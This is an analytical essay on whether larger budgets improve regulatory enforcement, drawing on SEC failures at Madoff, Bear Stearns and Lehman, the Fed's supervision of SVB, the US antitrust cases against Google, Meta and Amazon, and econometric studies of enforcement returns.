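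A shortage of staff probably explains some of the unfinished inspections. After Bear Stearns fell, the SEC asked Congress for dedicated funding and set out to expand the team from about 25 people to 40. At today's average cost per employee, the extra 15 would cost about $7.5 million a year, or about a third of one per cent of the SEC's budget. The SEC could have paid for them by cutting other work slightly, so the shortage reflected the priorities of the agency and Congress.

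A related programme shows both a shortage of staff and a reluctance to enforce the rules. It covered 146 broker-dealers with at least $20 million in capital, but the division reviewed only six firms' filings in depth. Nearly a third of the firms required to file had not done so, and the division had not enforced the requirement. Sending reminders and penalties to firms that file nothing takes far fewer people than reading 146 sets of filings closely.

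Cox thought the main problem was the SEC's lack of authority. Congress had not given it explicit power over the parent companies of investment banks, so firms could leave the programme whenever they liked, and he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". But his own division told the inspector general that it had always believed it could require a broker-dealer or its parent to raise capital or shrink its balance sheet.

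The SEC's rules may have given it the power to make demands on firms inside the programme, even though each firm could escape those demands by leaving. A firm that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and risked restrictions in Europe, so the SEC had some bargaining power, but it made little use of it. The inspector general's expert found no sign that the division had formally required, or informally pressed, Bear Stearns to raise more equity before March 2008.

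By late September 2008, Lehman had announced its bankruptcy and Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale to Bank of America. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had received approval to become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve.

### What it cost to understand Lehman

Lehman's bankruptcy revealed that the firm had concealed some of its debt in a way that a supervisor would have struggled to detect from its filings. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), prepared for the bankruptcy court, devotes one of its nine volumes to the practice, called Repo 105. A repo is in effect a short-term loan against securities. Lehman recorded some of these loans as sales, which made its debts look smaller in its published accounts.

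According to The Economist (2010), Valukas considered the resulting quarterly reports misleading and thought that Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had a case to answer. The auditor maintained that Lehman's reporting followed accounting principles. Valukas also found that the pool of cash and securities Lehman kept to survive a year of financial stress included assets the bank had already assigned. Three SEC monitors who worked largely from meetings and filings were poorly placed to discover either problem. Outside confirmation might have helped with the liquidity pool, since anyone with a claim on the assets could have told the monitors.

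The Lehman investigation cost $30 million and produced 2,200 pages, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The SEC's examination budget for 2027 would pay for about 15 such investigations. A supervisor does not need as much detail as a court does after a bankruptcy, so adequate supervision would cost less than that. Even so, understanding a bank as complicated as Lehman takes far more work than asking DTC whether Madoff owned the shares on his statements, and Lehman's bookkeeping added to the cost.

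### Bank supervisors and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have advantages that the SEC lacked before 2008. They have statutory power over the banks they supervise, and they assign examiners to particular large banks, sometimes on site. The Federal Reserve also pays for supervision from its own income, so it does not depend on an annual vote in Congress. If money, access and authority were enough, the Fed should have caught the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023.

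Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed the bank's directors and managers first. He also found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew larger and more complex. When they did identify weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank correct them. Barr wrote that they "failed to take forceful enough action" (quoted in Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

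The SEC's monitors at Bear Stearns had also identified weaknesses and failed to insist on a remedy. Cox had attributed this to their lack of a statutory mandate, but the Federal Reserve's supervisors had such a mandate and still held back, which weakens his explanation.

Barr attributed part of the Federal Reserve's reluctance to a shift in the stance of its supervisory policy, which he argued had lowered standards and impeded effective supervision, in a passage of the review highlighted by bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* disputes his emphasis on the 2018 loosening of rules for midsize banks and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening of financial conditions. That disagreement is mainly about why the bank got into trouble. The think tank does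 not deny that the supervisors failed once it was in trouble.

An examiner who works closely with a bank learns more about it, but that knowledge alone does not make the bank change. A senior regulator must be willing to impose a burden on a firm that is still profitable and obeys the written rules. A larger budget can pay for more examiners, but it does little to make their superiors back them in a dispute with the bank.

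### The SEC's budget and the argument about it

The SEC's budget grew by 63%, before adjusting for inflation, between 2012, when Voss called it paltry, and 2025. Since then, the agency has lost staff and its budget request has fallen. In the table below, the totals and staff numbers for 2024 to 2026 come from Atkins. The enforcement figures, the amount spent in 2025 and the larger total for 2027 come from Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026). The smaller total for 2027 and that year's examination budget come from Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026). The staff number for 2025 and the examination budget for 2026 are calculated from these sources.

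| Fiscal year | Total budget | Enforcement | Examinations | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1.321 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $2.149 billion | | | |
| 2025 | $2.149 billion enacted, $2.2 billion spent | $694 million | | about 4,550 |
| 2026 | $2.149 billion requested | $607 million (estimate) | about $471 million | about 4,100 |
| 2027 | $1.9 billion or $2.08 billion proposed | $634 million | $468.5 million | |

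The two totals for 2027 probably differ because one covers only the new money the SEC wants from Congress and the other covers everything it plans to spend. The total for 2026 is flat but includes a cut in existing work. Atkins noted that this total was about $100 million more than the SEC needed for its current operations at the lower staffing level.

Madoff escaped detection because nobody sent or followed up a few letters, and Bear Stearns' supervisors already knew it was a risk. Comparing the SEC with the markets it oversees, as Voss did and others who consider it underfunded often do, does not explain these failures. SEC chairs have also differed over resources. Cox's SEC wanted more people for the investment bank programme, while Atkins supported a flat budget with 447 fewer staff as part of a return to what he considers the agency's core mission.

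Opponents argue that the SEC has enough money but spends it on the wrong things, and its history gives this view considerable support. The agency ran duplicate examinations of Madoff, devoted most of an investigation to whether he should register, and left the inspection office responsible for five of the most important firms on Wall Street without a head. But misallocation is a stronger argument for managing the budget better than for cutting it, because an agency that assigns the wrong people to an examination will not necessarily choose better when it has fewer people.

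These cases cannot settle the question for either side. Inspectors general write long reports about disasters, but no comparable record exists of the frauds that routine examinations stopped early. A few failures can show what went wrong in each case, but not how much an extra dollar of funding improves oversight on average. Economists try to estimate that from many years of budgets and enforcement results.

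How the SEC has recently shrunk may matter more than how much. Its headcount fell by 15% within a fiscal year, to about 4,200 from a peak of around 5,000, according to The Trusted Professional's *SEC Faces Staffing Crossroads Amid Agency Retrenchment*. Many of those who left took early retirement or a buyout, and the legal and investment management divisions lost the most. Early retirement tends to remove people with long experience, which the teams that examined Madoff lacked. Jessica Magee, a securities lawyer at Holland & Knight, warned that newly registered investment advisers could wait longer for a review under the 2027 budget, because the staff already cannot cover all the registered firms.

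## Litigating against richer defendants: the antitrust cases against Google, Meta and Amazon

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are the two federal agencies that sue monopolists in the United States. Since 2020, both have sued technology companies far richer than they are. The Division has won two cases against Google. The FTC lost one against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and its case against Amazon is awaiting trial. A budget gap should hurt an agency more in court than in an examination, because each side's spending lowers the other's chance of winning.

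To win a monopolisation case, the government has to prove that the company has monopoly power in a particular market and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals, not just by offering a better product. The judge then chooses a remedy. A structural remedy makes the company sell part of its business, while a behavioural remedy restricts what it may do.

### What each side can spend

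The Antitrust Division figures below come from the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figures come from its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The Division also prosecutes crimes such as price-fixing, and the FTC also protects consumers from fraud, so only part of each budget pays for civil antitrust work.

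| | Antitrust Division | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted budget, 2025 | $233.0 million | $425.7 million |
| Enacted budget, 2026 | $245.0 million | $383.6 million |
| Request for 2027 | $244.8 million | $426.7 million |
| Part of the 2027 request for civil antitrust or competition work | $146.9 million | $213.0 million |
| Expected merger filing fees, 2027 | $286.3 million | $286.3 million |
| Full-time equivalent staff in the 2027 request | 741 | 1,183, of whom 600 work on competition |

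Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify both agencies and pay between $35,000 and $2.46 million, depending on the value of the deal. The agencies split the fees evenly, which would cover about two thirds of the FTC's request and more than the Division's entire request. According to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance*, the Division would also gain access to $41.5 million in surplus fees from 2027 and $61 million from earlier years. Together, these surplus fees could raise the Division's funds by 42%, even though its request looks flat. However, fee revenue depends on how many companies merge, so it doesn't rise when the agencies have more monopolists to sue.

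Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) that his agency's proposed increase was justified because lawsuits are expensive and it needs to hire economists, lawyers and paralegals. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has already lost many of its support staff. Its authorised positions fell from 910 in 2024 to 776 in 2026, and only ten of the 134 lost positions were for attorneys.

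The defendants do not publish what they spend on these cases. HYGO News' *Hawley*, an account of a Senate hearing in April 2025, quotes a witness who said enforcers have "about a tenth of the resources" of any one defendant. The witness also cited a former chief legal officer of Google, who had said publicly that the company had about $1 billion to manage legal risk.

Both figures are weak evidence. HYGO News identified the speaker as a nominee for a Justice Department post, but no nominee testified at the hearing that best fits the account. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Big Fixes for Big Tech* (2025) lists the witnesses as two company executives, the head of a publishers' group, a law professor and Morgan Harper of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The quoted witness gave no source for the "tenth". The $1 billion covered every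 kind of legal risk, over an unclear period. If Google had that much each year, it had nearly three times what both agencies want for civil antitrust work in 2027.

Even if the one-tenth figure is right, parity would be an odd way to spend the Division's money. The Division spends about $330,000 a year per employee, so a team of 40 would cost about $13 million. Matching a defendant that spends ten times as much would take $132 million, or 90% of the civil budget, while the Division is litigating five civil conduct cases besides the two against Google. In *Morgan Harper's Testimony at Senate Antitrust Subcommittee Hearing* (2025), Harper herself called for breaking up the largest technology companies and holding their leaders personally accountable, not for equal budgets.

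### What money buys at each stage

When an antitrust agency investigates a company, it can compel the company, its competitors and its customers to hand over documents and answer questions before it files a suit. The company pays to search its own files, and it can also pay lawyers to narrow the agency's demands and economists to argue that the agency has no case. The agency pays for staff who can judge whether the case is worth bringing, but more money does not ensure that it will sue. The FTC investigated Google's search business and closed the investigation in January 2013 without suing. The Justice Department filed its own search case almost eight years later.

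In discovery, the two sides obtain each other's documents and question witnesses under oath. The Division reviewed 343 terabytes of data in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2022. New documents often wait several weeks before lawyers can read them, and the Division's leaders meet routinely to decide which to load first. Because its systems are outdated, staff spend up to half their time on basic manual tasks. A defendant can add to the backlog by producing unnecessary documents.

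The Division has a reason to stress these problems in a budget request, but the backlog is a plausible example of too little money slowing an investigation. The Division asks for office technologies "comparable to those used by opposing counsel", which would be parity on one narrow task. It requests $53.8 million for all its information technology in 2027, a small sum for any of the companies it is suing.

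Companies can also withhold or destroy evidence. Google let employees' chat messages delete themselves after 24 hours, even when it had a duty to preserve them. The judges in both Google cases criticised this, though enough evidence survived for the government to win. Penalties for incomplete answers to an agency can be small. Amedisys, a health care company, paid $1.1 million for falsely certifying that it had responded fully to the Division's requests during a $3.3 billion merger.

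Expert witnesses, mostly economists, then define the market and estimate the harm. Money can buy new evidence at this stage. For the Meta trial, Meta's side commissioned an experiment in which an economist paid people to use Facebook or Instagram less and recorded where they spent the time instead. To run its own version, the FTC would have needed enough money to pay the participants and a good economist, but not Meta's wealth.

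At trial, the judge can limit the advantage of having more money. In the Microsoft case, each side could call only twelve witnesses, apart from rebuttal. Microsoft could still pay for better preparation, but it could not wear down the government by calling many more witnesses.

If the government wins, the parties argue about the remedy, often in a second hearing with new experts. The defendant knows its own systems better than anyone and can describe in detail what might break if it had to sell one of them. The government needs engineers who can judge whether those warnings are true.

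An appeal usually costs less than a trial, because the judges work mainly from the existing record and limit the length of the briefs. But it can take years, and the court may suspend the remedy in the meantime.

### From IBM to Amazon

The outcomes of six large monopolisation cases differ widely, and so does the time each took to reach trial.

| Case | Complaint | Start of trial | Months to trial | Position in late 2026 |
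|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. IBM | January 1969 | May 1975 | 76 | Government dropped the case in 1982 |
| United States v. Microsoft | May 1998 | October 1998 | 5 | Government won; an appeal court reversed the breakup order, and the parties settled |
| United States v. Google (search) | October 2020 | September 2023 | 35 | Government won; judge refused the sale of Chrome; both sides appealed |
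| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | April 2025 | 52 | FTC lost in November 2025 and appealed |
| United States v. Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 | September 2024 | 20 | Government won on most claims; judge refused a breakup; Google plans to appeal |
| FTC v. Amazon | September 2023 | February 2027 (scheduled) | 41 | Awaiting trial |

The IBM case is the classic example of a government losing because it was worn down. The Justice Department accused IBM of monopolising general-purpose computers, and the trial lasted about 700 days in court. In January 1982, the head of the Antitrust Division, William Baxter, concluded that the case had no merit and dropped it. By then, IBM was selling a personal computer, a product that had barely existed when the case began.

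IBM could afford to fight for 13 years, but the government also prolonged the case by taking almost three years to present its side and repeatedly changing what it wanted to prove. A larger budget might have paid for more staff, but a narrower case would probably have helped more.

Microsoft was also much richer than the Antitrust Division, but the government took it to trial within five months. The government mainly claimed that Microsoft had used its power over personal computer operating systems to shut out Netscape's web browser. The Division hired David Boies, a private trial lawyer who had once defended IBM, and relied heavily on Microsoft's internal e-mails and the recorded testimony of its chairman, Bill Gates.

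Microsoft avoided a breakup for several reasons that had little to do with its legal budget. In June 2001, the appeal court unanimously upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but it reversed the order to split the company in two, partly because the trial judge had not held a hearing on the remedy and had spoken to reporters about the case. The Justice Department, under a new administration, then stopped seeking a breakup.

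### Google's two defeats and two escapes

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, partly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The government used these contracts as evidence against Google, which had paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021 alone.

Google fared better on the remedy. In September 2025, Mehta banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement. He thought the government had overreached by seeking the sale of Chrome, because Google had not used it to carry out the illegal restraints. The rise of AI chatbots during the case also made him cautious about how far to intervene in the market.

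The advertising case followed a similar course. Website publishers use a program called an ad server to manage their ad space, and an exchange to auction it to advertisers. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had monopolised both markets and illegally tied its ad server to its exchange, AdX. But she rejected the government's claim about a third market, for the networks that advertisers use.

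The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the final auction logic of its ad server and possibly sell the rest of the server later. Judge Brinkema refused all three requests in September 2026. The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that she relied on the Microsoft appeal. Under that precedent, a breakup requires a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly, which is harder to prove than the violation itself. Lawful advantages, such as the many advertisers who use Google's buying tools, had also helped AdX grow.

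Brinkema also thought that selling AdX would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", according to the National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reported that she had worried during the trial about the lack of a credible buyer, since a purchase by a company such as Microsoft would need its own antitrust review.

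The legal standard explains most of this result. Money may have somewhat influenced the practical objections, because Google could support its warnings with knowledge that the government had to reconstruct from outside. A richer Division might have produced a more convincing plan for the sale, but it could not have changed the precedent or removed Google's lawful advantages.

The behavioural remedies are still substantial. Google must let competing ad servers receive bids from AdX on equal terms and stop several auction practices that favoured its own exchange. The government's expert estimated that ending just one of these practices would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. A monitor will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code. The order lasts six years instead of the 15 the government requested, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules,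 appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.

The Department of Justice (2026) described the decision as "substantial relief". Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, expected the two Google rulings together to change very little for the company's monopolies. Who is right depends largely on whether anyone can enforce the new rules. Justice Department lawyers had warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect" (Boston 25 News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*). Google estimates that its ad exchange handles 55 million requests per second.

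When a judge refuses to order a breakup, resources become more important after the trial, because behavioural rules need checking for as long as they last. A sale is expensive and difficult to arrange, but once it is complete, the former owner has less opportunity to favour the business it sold. Judges can make the defendant pay much of the monitoring cost. Microsoft, for example, had to pay for the technical committee that monitored its compliance after 2002.

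### Meta, Amazon and the difference a legal claim makes

The FTC accused Meta of keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency proposed a market made up of services for keeping up with friends and family. Facebook and Instagram dominated that market because it excluded TikTok and YouTube.

In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in its case against Meta. He required the FTC to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, not just when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. By 2025, people were using Facebook and Instagram largely to watch short videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok. Boasberg concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Meta's apps, and that Meta did not have a monopoly in that market.

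The FTC lost its case against Meta mainly because of how the court defined the market, though delay also contributed. The FTC might have had a better chance if the trial had taken place before TikTok grew so large. But Meta did not cause all of the delay. The FTC had let it buy Instagram and WhatsApp and waited years before suing. In 2021 Judge Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint because it gave too little support for the claim that Meta dominated the market, so the FTC had to file a new one. Meta's money probably helped it produce better evidence about where its users spent their time, but the market had in fact changed.

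The Amazon monopoly case has not reached a verdict, so it is not yet evidence for or against the view that regulators need budgets as large as those of the firms they regulate. The FTC and a group of states accuse Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and of pressing sellers to use its delivery services.

In a separate case, the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent. In March 2025, an FTC lawyer asked the judge to postpone the trial because of severe shortages of money and staff. He withdrew the statement later that day and told the judge that the agency had the resources it needed. Amazon settled in September, a few days into the trial, for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The total is almost six times the FTC's requested budget for 2027.

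The FTC faced the same rich company, Amazon, in both cases. In the Prime case, it did not have to define a market or prove monopoly power, and the law specified fairly precisely what companies had to disclose before charging a customer. Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken that law by collecting billing details too early. Because the rule was specific, the FTC had less to prove and Amazon had fewer issues to spend money contesting.

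### Who gains from delay

A company accused of monopolisation usually gains from delay because it can keep earning money from the disputed practice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that publishers sold $10 billion of advertising a year through AdX. A fee of 20% instead of 16.6% would earn Google an extra $340 million a year, more than twice the Antitrust Division's civil budget. The extra revenue would come to about $470 million over the 16 and a half months between Brinkema's finding of liability and her decision on the remedy. A defendant could therefore reasonably spend tens of millions of dollars to postpone an order.

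A richer defendant has an advantage because it can pay for years of litigation out of the profits at stake. The agency must pay its team from an annual budget, and experienced lawyers may leave before the case ends. Delay also gives the market time to change, which hurt the FTC's case against Meta and reduced the government's chances of a breakup in the Google search case.

Even the prospect of delay can affect a decision. Digiday reported that Brinkema was concerned a higher court would almost certainly suspend an order to sell AdX, possibly for years, while behavioural remedies could begin to work within a year. A company that can credibly threaten a long appeal may therefore get a milder remedy.

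But the defendant does not control the whole schedule. Brinkema took more than nine months after closing arguments to decide the advertising remedy. Google also does not always want to wait. The search remedies took effect in February 2026, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the company joined the Justice Department in asking for a hearing as early as December 9.

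The search remedies did not work immediately after taking effect. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to hand over any data. A technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, the privacy protections and the definition of a competitor. Google also wanted to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI, arguing that their products did not exist in the period the case covered. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that in October Google was still objecting to the government's plans for carrying out the order.

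In merger cases, an agency's smaller budget is less of a handicap because delay tends to work in its favour. The companies want to complete their deal, and while they wait they pay for financing and risk losing staff and customers. The Division counts 28 mergers that companies have abandoned since November 2021 during its investigations or lawsuits. One was Adobe's $20 billion purchase of Figma, a design software company, although that deal also faced objections in Britain and the European Union.

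### States, hired lawyers and private plaintiffs

State attorneys general can add staff and money to a federal case. Seventeen states joined the Justice Department's advertising case against Google. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) described state attorneys general as increasingly driving antitrust outcomes, both with the federal agencies and on their own.

The states also give a case some protection if the federal government changes its mind. In the search appeal, they are asking for a ban on payments for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports their argument that without a ban, Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." But the states cannot make up for a federal agency that does not want to sue unless they are willing to pay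 for experts and years of discovery themselves.

An agency can also hire outside counsel, as the Justice Department did with Boies, to get a skilled trial lawyer for one case without permanently employing one at private-sector pay. Texas went further and used private law firms in its own advertising case against Google. Some states pay such firms a share of what they recover, which moves part of the financial risk to the lawyers but may also lead them to prefer a large payment over a change in the company's conduct.

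Private follow-on suits increase what a defendant stands to lose. American antitrust law lets injured companies and consumers claim three times their damages. A final judgment won by the government can help many of these plaintiffs prove their cases, and the government pays to establish the violation only once. After the judgment against Microsoft, the company paid $750 million in a settlement with AOL, which had bought Netscape.

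Private plaintiffs can also sue before regulators do. The video game maker Epic Games sued Google over its Android app store and won before a jury in 2023. The Antitrust Division filed a brief about remedies in the appeal, and the appeal court agreed with its argument about digital markets. The brief cost the Division far less than bringing the case would have.

Few private plaintiffs are in Epic's position. The witness in the HYGO News account said that law firms hesitate to risk suing a large technology company and that smaller businesses fear retaliation. Senator Josh Hawley proposed higher damages to make such suits more attractive, and the witness suggested rewards like those in securities law. Both ideas would bring private money into enforcement, but they could encourage weak claims that a company settles only because a trial would cost more.

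### Rules set in advance in Europe

The European Union has tried to avoid the most expensive parts of a monopolisation case. Its Digital Markets Act lists duties for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates mainly by revenue and number of users. For instance, a gatekeeper may not favour its own services in search results. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue if it shows that the company broke a duty, without having to define a market or prove harm to competition in each case.

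The first cases under the Act moved faster than the American ones. The Commission opened investigations of Apple, Meta and Google in March 2024, shortly after the duties took effect. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million thirteen months later, but did not fine Google until July 2026. Even that wait was shorter than the time the American search case took to reach trial.

Ordinary European competition law is slower. The Commission opened an investigation of Google's advertising technology in June 2021 and fined the company €2.95 billion in September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reported the Commission's position that only selling part of Google's services would fix the conduct, although the American judge decided otherwise. Both authorities examined similar behaviour by the same company, so Google's wealth alone cannot explain why they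 disagreed about the remedy.

Rules set in advance leave a company fewer questions to fight over, but the remaining ones can still take years to settle. The Act required Google to share search data with competitors from March 2024. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google had to do it, around the time the American court's order on search data was taking effect. Apple and Meta have challenged their fines in court.

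Such rules can also leave users worse off. Apple held back some new features in Europe and blamed the Act. A fixed rule may forbid harmless practices or miss new harmful ones. The Union accepted these risks in return for cheaper and quicker enforcement, and it took a similar approach to AI models in its AI Act.

### Why six cases cannot measure the effect of a budget

The American agencies have failed in all three recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. They have also won two of the three liability trials. The failed breakups could support the view that money decides these cases, and the liability wins could count against it, but neither shows what would have happened with a different budget.

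Each defendant was much richer than the agency that sued it, so we can't compare these results with those of an equally matched agency. We also don't know how much either side spent on each case. The legal claims, judges and markets differed too, and any of these differences could have affected the result more than another $10 million in spending.

The agencies also chose which companies to sue. A lack of money may mainly affect the cases that never reach court, since the Division's outdated technology reduces its capacity to take on new matters. An agency with more money might sue more often without winning a larger share of its cases. Its success rate could even fall if it used the money to bring cases it had previously considered too difficult.

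## What studies find an extra dollar of enforcement buys

The marginal return on an enforcement budget is the extra compliance, detection or recovered money that one more unit of budget brings. A raw correlation between budgets and outcomes does not measure it. Legislatures often raise an agency's budget after a scandal, when there are already many violations to find, and a larger staff finds violations that a smaller one would have missed. Budgets and recorded violations therefore rise together, even if the extra money makes firms more honest. A correlation can also make enforcement look more effective than it is, because a country with a prosperous stock market can afford a large regulator that did little to make the market prosper.

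Research on policing shows how easily studies can miss a real effect. *Public Enforcement of Securities Market Rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) cites a 1988 review in which 18 of 22 studies found no sign that police presence deterred crime. Cities with a lot of crime tend to hire more police, which can hide any deterrent effect.

### Comparing countries

In 2006, the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer scored securities regulators around the world on their formal powers, such as their authority to investigate and their independence from the government. Stock markets were larger where the law required more disclosure and made private lawsuits easier, but the regulator's powers seemed to make little difference. The World Bank accepted this conclusion and advised governments that private monitoring did more for securities markets than public enforcement.

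Jackson and Roe objected in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009) that an agency may have powers it cannot afford to use. They measured each regulator's budget relative to the national economy and its staff relative to the population. France scored well above average on formal powers, but its regulator had a budget of only $28,900 per $1 billion of national income, about a third of the average. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulatory staff per million people, while Spain had just over eight.

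With these measures, public enforcement did seem to matter. Jackson and Roe's main sample had budgets for 34 countries and staff numbers for 38. Countries with better-funded regulators had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed companies and more new share offerings, even after adjustments for national wealth, the efficiency of the courts and private enforcement. A budget higher by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely figures differ) went with a stock market nearly twice as large relative to the economy. A similarly higher score for disclosure rules went with a market less than 20% larger.

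However, a budget increase of one standard deviation was $108,600 per $1 billion of national income, which is more than the United States' entire budget of about $83,000 per $1 billion. The result therefore compares countries whose regulators have very different budgets, and it is a poor guide to what the SEC would achieve with a 5% larger budget.

A few unusual countries also influenced the estimates. Nigeria's recorded regulatory budget, relative to the size of its economy, was about four times that of the United States. Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point, corruption or overstaffing. Removing Nigeria strengthened their result. But when they used a method that gives less weight to unusual countries, the link between resources and market size was statistically significant in only half of the tests.

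Jackson and Roe also tested for diminishing returns, where each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Some tests showed signs of this, but the effect was often very small, and bigger budgets were still associated with larger markets across almost the whole range they observed. Bigger budgets were not associated with more widely spread share ownership, and were not closely linked to market efficiency or stability.

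Jackson and Roe expected enforcement and markets to affect each other, because investors in a large market press the government to protect them. In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Jackson and Jeffery Zhang argued that later research with better data had established that enforcement affects markets rather than the reverse. They relied partly on studies of the SEC, which avoid comparing countries as different as Canada and Nigeria but have other gaps.

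### Sixty years of SEC budgets

Lohse and his co-authors collected the SEC's budgets and case counts from its annual reports for 1946 to 2010. They measured misconduct by the number of injunctions the SEC sought. An injunction is a court order to stop a violation that is under way or about to happen.

They then tested which series helped to predict the other. They used a vector autoregression, which forecasts each year's budget and injunctions from the previous two years of both. If past budgets improve the forecast of injunctions, economists say that the budget "Granger-causes" injunctions. This establishes an order in time, but a third factor could still drive both. Over the full period, past budgets helped to predict injunctions, but past injunctions did not help to predict budgets.

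After an unexpected increase of typical size in the SEC's budget, injunctions fell by 11% within five years and by 14% within ten. When Lohse and colleagues added the cases that the SEC brings before its own judges, the declines were 9% and 13%. The number of investigations rose for the first year or two and then fell. Deterrence would produce this pattern, since the agency would first investigate more and firms would then commit fewer violations.

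The weakness is that nobody can count the violations the SEC missed. Fewer injunctions indicate better compliance only if the agency is as willing to seek them as before. With a larger budget, the SEC might pursue fewer, more complicated cases, which would reduce injunctions without improving compliance. Madoff's fraud, for example, would not have appeared as misconduct in this data during the years the SEC failed to detect it.

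Lohse and colleagues put the SEC's 2010 budget at $1.6 billion, which is hard to reconcile with its budget of $1.321 billion two years later. Even if the 2010 figure is wrong, the error does not explain their main result, because budgets still predicted injunctions when they ended the data in 2006.

### Comparing offices inside the SEC

Comparing offices within one agency removes one source of confusion, because national events affect all of them in the same year. Blackburne (2014), in *Regulatory Oversight and Financial Reporting Incentives*, obtained unpublished staff and salary figures for the SEC offices that review companies' filings, each of which covers particular industries. His data cover 11 offices from 2003 to 2012 and 5,159 firms whose filings they reviewed.

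Blackburne measured an office's capacity as its budget in dollars per megabyte of its companies' filings, adjusted for several characteristics of their industries. He compared capacity with the quality of the companies' accounts, using discretionary accruals as one sign of manipulation. These are the part of reported earnings that is based on managers' estimates instead of cash and that a standard accounting model cannot explain. The ranges below come from different versions of his calculations.

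| Outcome | Increase in review capacity | Change for the average firm |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | One standard deviation | 4.9% to 9.7% smaller |
| Accounts that the firm later has to correct | From the 25th to the 75th percentile | 0.40 to 0.46 percentage points less likely, compared with an overall rate of 2.2% |
| Misleading disclosures that lead to a class action | From the 25th to the 75th percentile | 0.37 to 0.44 percentage points less likely, compared with an overall rate of 1.1% |
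| Gap between buying and selling prices of the firm's shares | One standard deviation | 2.5% to 8.8% narrower |

The second and third results are large for offices of about 35 people. Better reviews seem to have prevented roughly a fifth of the corrections and more than a third of the class actions over misleading disclosures.

Two checks make these results more believable. The previous year's capacity did not predict the quality of the accounts, so a slow industry trend probably doesn't explain them. The effects also disappeared when Blackburne assigned firms to offices at random.

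But the SEC did not distribute its money at random. Industries whose firms supported more members of Congress with influence over the agency tended to get less review. For each additional candidate supported per firm, the office's budget was between $56,000 and $208,000 lower. Politically active firms may also keep their accounts differently from other firms. The measure of capacity has another flaw. Companies that file longer documents may have more complicated businesses and make more mistakes, however much the SEC spends on reading those documents. Blackburne warned policymakers that he had not weighed the benefits against the costs.

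### Cheaper enforcement and diminishing returns

A different method produced a much smaller estimate. *Assessing the SEC's Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Chuan Chen, Yanrong Jia, Xiumin Martin and Bernardo Silveira, summarises their work, which models the choices that the SEC and large firms make. In the model, the SEC tries to minimise the sum of the harm from misconduct, its own enforcement costs and firms' costs of reducing misconduct. Each firm then decides how far to manipulate its accounts.

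The researchers used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to estimate the model. Congress passed the act after a series of accounting scandals, and the SEC became stricter with large firms. The researchers compared accounts from 1996 to 1999 with those from 2002 to 2005 and calculated the effect of making enforcement 10% cheaper for the SEC. Average penalties would rise by 6.0%, but manipulation, measured by discretionary accruals, would fall by only 0.8%. They concluded that a larger budget might do little to reduce misconduct.

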